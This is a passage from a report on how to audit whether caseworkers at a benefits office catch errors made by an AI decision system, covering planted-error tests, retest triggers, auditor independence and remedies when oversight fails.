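An experiment helps an office choose between arrangements but may add little confidence that the current one works. Suppose a new screen has an even chance of raising the benefits office's detection rate from 60% to 70%, and otherwise wouldn't help. The rise would prevent 60 wrongful refusals a year, worth €30,000 if each does €500 of harm, so the expected gain is €15,000 a year. An experiment large enough to detect the rise might cost twice as much as the €33,200 test, and would then take more than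 four years to pay for itself. Skipping the experiment will often make sense for a single office, but a provider with fifty customers could recover the cost within weeks of introducing the better screen everywhere.

### When the checklist result is clear

Unlike Langer and colleagues' proposal, the staged audit tests offices that have clearly passed the checklist, because a test is most informative there. If an office has passed the checklist, the test will raise confidence from 58% to 92% if the office passes and lower it to 13% if it fails. If an office has failed the checklist, even a passed test would raise confidence only from 14% to 60%, and the auditor already knows what the office has to fix.

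A rule that sends only unclear cases to testing would also encourage offices to avoid the test by improving their paperwork. And many unclear results don't need an expensive test. For example, if the manual and the caseworkers disagree about whether an override requires a signature, the auditor can ask someone to override a recommendation while she watches.

Langer and colleagues may have meant something broader by a clear result. If a result is clear only when it settles whether overseers catch errors, hardly any passed checklist counts as clear, and their rule is almost the same as the rule given here.

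A better objection to testing every office that passes the checklist is the cost, which would be almost €55 million for all 1,650 offices. A compromise, based on the PCAOB's principle that evidence should increase with risk, is to always test where a missed error could deprive someone of their home, income or health, and to test only a random sample of passing offices where the harm is small. If a regulator tested 100 of the 1,650 offices at random, about 44 would fail. The regulator would then know roughly how often offices that pass the checklist fail the test, and could write a better checklist.

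### The staged audit at the benefits office

The auditor begins with a list of 40 items, ten of them essential. The office meets 38. It fails one essential item because every override needs a supervisor's signature, and caseworkers say they avoid asking for one. The office drops the requirement. The auditor returns a month later, when the new rule has been in use long enough to judge, and finds that caseworkers now override recommendations on their own.

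During her visits she also uses the provider's manual, past appeals and interviews to list the system's known failures. The system misreads payslips, overlooks documents and relies on an outdated address register.

After three months she turns to the records. She draws 45 files at random, and in all of them the log shows that the caseworker opened the income documents. The blind second review puts the detection rate at about 50%, with a plausible range of 40% to nearly 70%. The office's minimum of 60% falls inside that range, so the records don't show whether the detection rate meets it, and she goes on to planted errors.

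The office also requires that caseworkers reject no more than 10% of correct recommendations. At the ten-to-one ratio used earlier, review that exactly met both limits would cut total harm by 41%. The auditor counts a limit as met only if every value within the margin of error satisfies it. She applies the 60% minimum to each type of error separately.

Each caseworker gets eight errors that the file would reveal, and one from the address register that it wouldn't:

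| Type of error | Caught | Detection rate, with margin of error | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misread payslip | 38 of 48 | 79% (68% to 91%) | Pass |
| Overlooked document | 19 of 48 | 40% (26% to 53%) | Fail |
| Outdated address register | 0 of 12 | 0% | Fail |

They also reject 17 of 288 correct recommendations, or 6%, which is within the limit. Caseworkers handle payslips well but are poor at noticing when the system has overlooked something. If the auditor had reported only the total for errors that the file reveals, 57 out of 96, readers would not have seen this difference, and the office would have seemed to miss its target by only one percentage point.

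The debrief shows that this happened because caseworkers mistook the on-screen summary of the documents the system used for a list of everything in the file. The provider then adds a list of the documents that the system didn't read. In a second test with new errors, caseworkers catch 36 of 48 overlooked documents (75%, with a margin of 63% to 87%). The auditor also includes 12 payslip errors to check whether the new list distracts caseworkers, who catch 10 of them. Caseworkers wrongly reject 8 of 180 correct recommendations.

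The system uses an outdated address register, which a new screen won't fix. Until the provider connects the system to an up-to-date register, caseworkers decide without the system whenever the applicant or their partner has moved in the past year.

The provider also offers a version of the screen that makes caseworkers tick off every document before they decide, which takes longer. The simpler list has already passed, so the office doesn't need an experiment, though it might want one if ticking off every document seemed likely to catch many more errors.

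A quarter of the test files contained an error, compared with one in 20 files in normal work, so the auditor should report that the detection rate may be lower in live use. She can check this with a second review of the next few months' decisions.

### When to test again

AS 2201, a financial auditing standard, gives a partial rule for how often to repeat a test. An auditor can rely on last year's test of a fully automated control if she can verify that nobody has changed the control, because software doesn't get tired or careless as human overseers do. An auditor therefore can't carry over results for human overseers in the same way. Under the standard, she can still test less after a good year if little has changed, but she should vary the timing and methods so that the company can't predict them.

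FDA lets a manufacturer that modifies a device limit the new test to the tasks the modification affects. If the manufacturer submits no new test because its changes don't affect any critical task, FDA's May 2026 rules on paperwork require it to explain why in writing, according to FDA Law Blog's *FDA Issues Final Guidance for Content of Human Factors Information* (2026). An office that decides not to retest after an update could write a similar note, which an auditor could later compare with the appeals.

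For the benefits office, the triggers might look like this:

| What happens | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| The provider updates the model or the screen | Planted errors of the types that the update could affect |
| Four of the twelve caseworkers leave within a year | A test of their replacements |
| A new kind of case grows to a tenth of all applications | Planted errors written for that kind of case |
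| Managers cut the time per file or set a new target | The checklist items on workload, then all types of planted error |
| Appeals or second reviews suggest that detection has fallen below 60% | The records stage, then all types of planted error |
| None of these happens for a year | A small test of a few dozen errors, on dates that staff don't know |

The thresholds are guesses, but an office can reason about them. If the four who leave catch 70% of errors and their replacements catch 40%, the office's detection rate falls by ten percentage points, which is about the margin of error in a typical test. A smaller change would be hard to detect.

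A good result should also lapse as soon as there is evidence against it. Under IEC 62366-1, a manufacturer that has followed the process may presume that its device is acceptably safe to use until objective evidence shows otherwise, for example from monitoring after sale. A pass on an oversight test should likewise lapse after a run of successful appeals, even if the test is only two months old.

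*Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* (Levitina, 2024) goes further and calls for continuous assessment of whether human control works. Levitina suggests that data protection impact assessments, which many organisations must already do, should include a performance review of the human reviewers. The office would then retest regularly, though an annual form can also become routine. She also warns of "compliance washing", where organisations put compliance with the rules ahead of protecting people.

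### Who should do the audit

An office manager who tests her own caseworkers has a reason to choose easy errors. In *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026) grade auditors by who controls them. People who review themselves get the lowest grade, followed by a second team in the same reporting line, then a separate organisation that the audited body pays. The highest grade goes to an auditor whom someone else appoints and pays, and who has enforceable rights of access. They designed the scale for audits of AI agents, and think that a system which scores applications for a human needs only a conventional audit, but grading auditors by who controls them applies equally well to the office.

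They also grade the evidence by who could have altered it, and an audit's overall grade is the lowest of its individual grades. An audit by someone the national benefits agency appointed would therefore still get a low grade if it relied on logs that the provider could edit.

Most towns won't get an auditor of the highest grade, but not every stage needs one. The office's own staff could collect the documents and check the 45 files, with an outsider repeating some of their work. AS 2201 allows something similar if the people who did the work are competent and objective, but competence can't make up for low objectivity. An outsider should still choose the planted errors, because a biased choice would do the most damage at that stage.

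The provider may offer its own test results instead. Financial auditors face the same situation when a company outsources part of its accounting and gives them a report on the contractor's controls. Under AS 2201, a report that only describes the controls is not evidence that they work. If a report includes test results, the auditor looks at what the tests covered and when they were done. A test the provider ran on volunteers two years ago would be weak evidence that oversight works at the benefits office.

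If the office pays the auditor, she may worry about losing the next contract if her report is critical. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which covers audits of leading AI companies, recommends safeguards standard in finance, such as a public register of conflicts of interest, a waiting period before staff move between auditor and client, and limits on selling the client other services. At the least, the firm that trained the caseworkers shouldn't also test them.

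An office might try to save money by having an AI model do the blind second review. This works badly if the reviewer shares a model with the benefits system, because the two will tend to make the same mistakes. If each misses a share *p* of errors, and the correlation between their misses is ρ, the formula that Ghanem and Al-Bander use gives the share that both miss as

p² + ρp(1 − p)

Suppose a review and another check each miss 40% of errors. If their misses are unrelated, 16% of errors get past both. That share rises to 28% if the correlation between their misses is 0.5, and to 40% if it is perfect, in which case the review adds nothing.

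The auditor also needs access to the staff list, the screen, the complete logs and a sample of files, and permission to hold private interviews and plant errors. If a company restricts the scope of a financial audit, AS 2201 requires the auditor to decline to give an opinion or to withdraw. An auditor of AI oversight should do the same when the office refuses something essential, rather than accept the manager's word. A report that the office didn't allow a test is more useful to applicants than a pass based on the checklist alone.

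Diakopoulos (2026), in *Auditing AI Behavior*, argues that audits produce information that other people have to act on. The audit report should therefore go to someone who can order changes, such as the council or agency that funds the office, as well as to the manager whose arrangements it criticises.

### When oversight fails

The office has to protect applicants before it starts repairs. It could hold every refusal in the affected category until a second caseworker has decided the case without seeing the recommendation.

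The office should also reopen old cases, starting with refusals where the file contains a document that the system didn't use. If 30 of the 50 monthly errors involve an overlooked document, and caseworkers miss 60% of these, then the office issued 18 wrong decisions every month, or 216 in the year before the audit. Financial auditors who find a deficient control similarly reconsider how much of the accounts they need to check directly.

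**Redesign.** Device makers rank the ways to reduce a risk. The best is a design that makes the mistake impossible, followed by a safeguard such as an alarm, and then by warnings and training, which depend on people's memory. For the overlooked documents, the best remedy is a system that reads every document, followed by a list of unread documents, and then by a course that reminds caseworkers to look for them. The office has to test whichever change it makes. The FDA doesn't accept a promise to fix a dangerous flaw in the next version, and an auditor shouldn't accept one from a provider.

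If oversight works only for some cases, the office can limit the system to those cases. Gaube and colleagues give an example from radiology, where a committee limits an AI system to certain groups of patients, and a clinical lead suspends it for the affected conditions and reports the problem to the vendor.

The benefits office could also show caseworkers only the system's recommendations to grant. If the system recommends refusing 200 of the 1,000 applications, caseworkers would decide those 200 from scratch. At 15 minutes each instead of five, that takes an extra 33 hours a month, or under three hours per caseworker. The caseworkers would soon realise that a missing recommendation means the system recommended refusal, so the office should hide the recommendation on some of the other files too.

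**Withdrawal.** The office should stop using the system if redesigned oversight still fails and no narrower use is safe. FDA accepts a remaining risk of serious mistakes only if the manufacturer shows that it can't practically reduce the risk further and that the benefits outweigh it. An office could reasonably apply the same test. Levitina mentions that SyRI, a Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud, ended after six years because of discrimination, and that the Home Office suspended a British visa system after accusations of racism. She attributes both outcomes to the discriminatory algorithm, not to a test of the people overseeing it.

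The office can withdraw a system more easily if it can still do the work without one. Before launch, the office should write down who would decide the applications instead, how long this would take and what result would lead it to withdraw the system. Otherwise the manager will have to decide whether to withdraw it with 1,000 applications waiting and a strong reason to keep it running.

Withdrawing the system can leave applicants worse off. Suppose it makes fewer harmful mistakes than caseworkers do alone, but the caseworkers can't spot the mistakes it does make. More families would get a wrong decision if the office withdrew the system, but keeping it would mean relying on oversight that doesn't work, when the AI Act requires that people can oversee such a system effectively. Easier appeals and random checks by investigators would catch some of the errors, but it is unclear whether they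 would satisfy the law. Gaube and colleagues list how to respond when meaningful oversight isn't achievable as an open research question.
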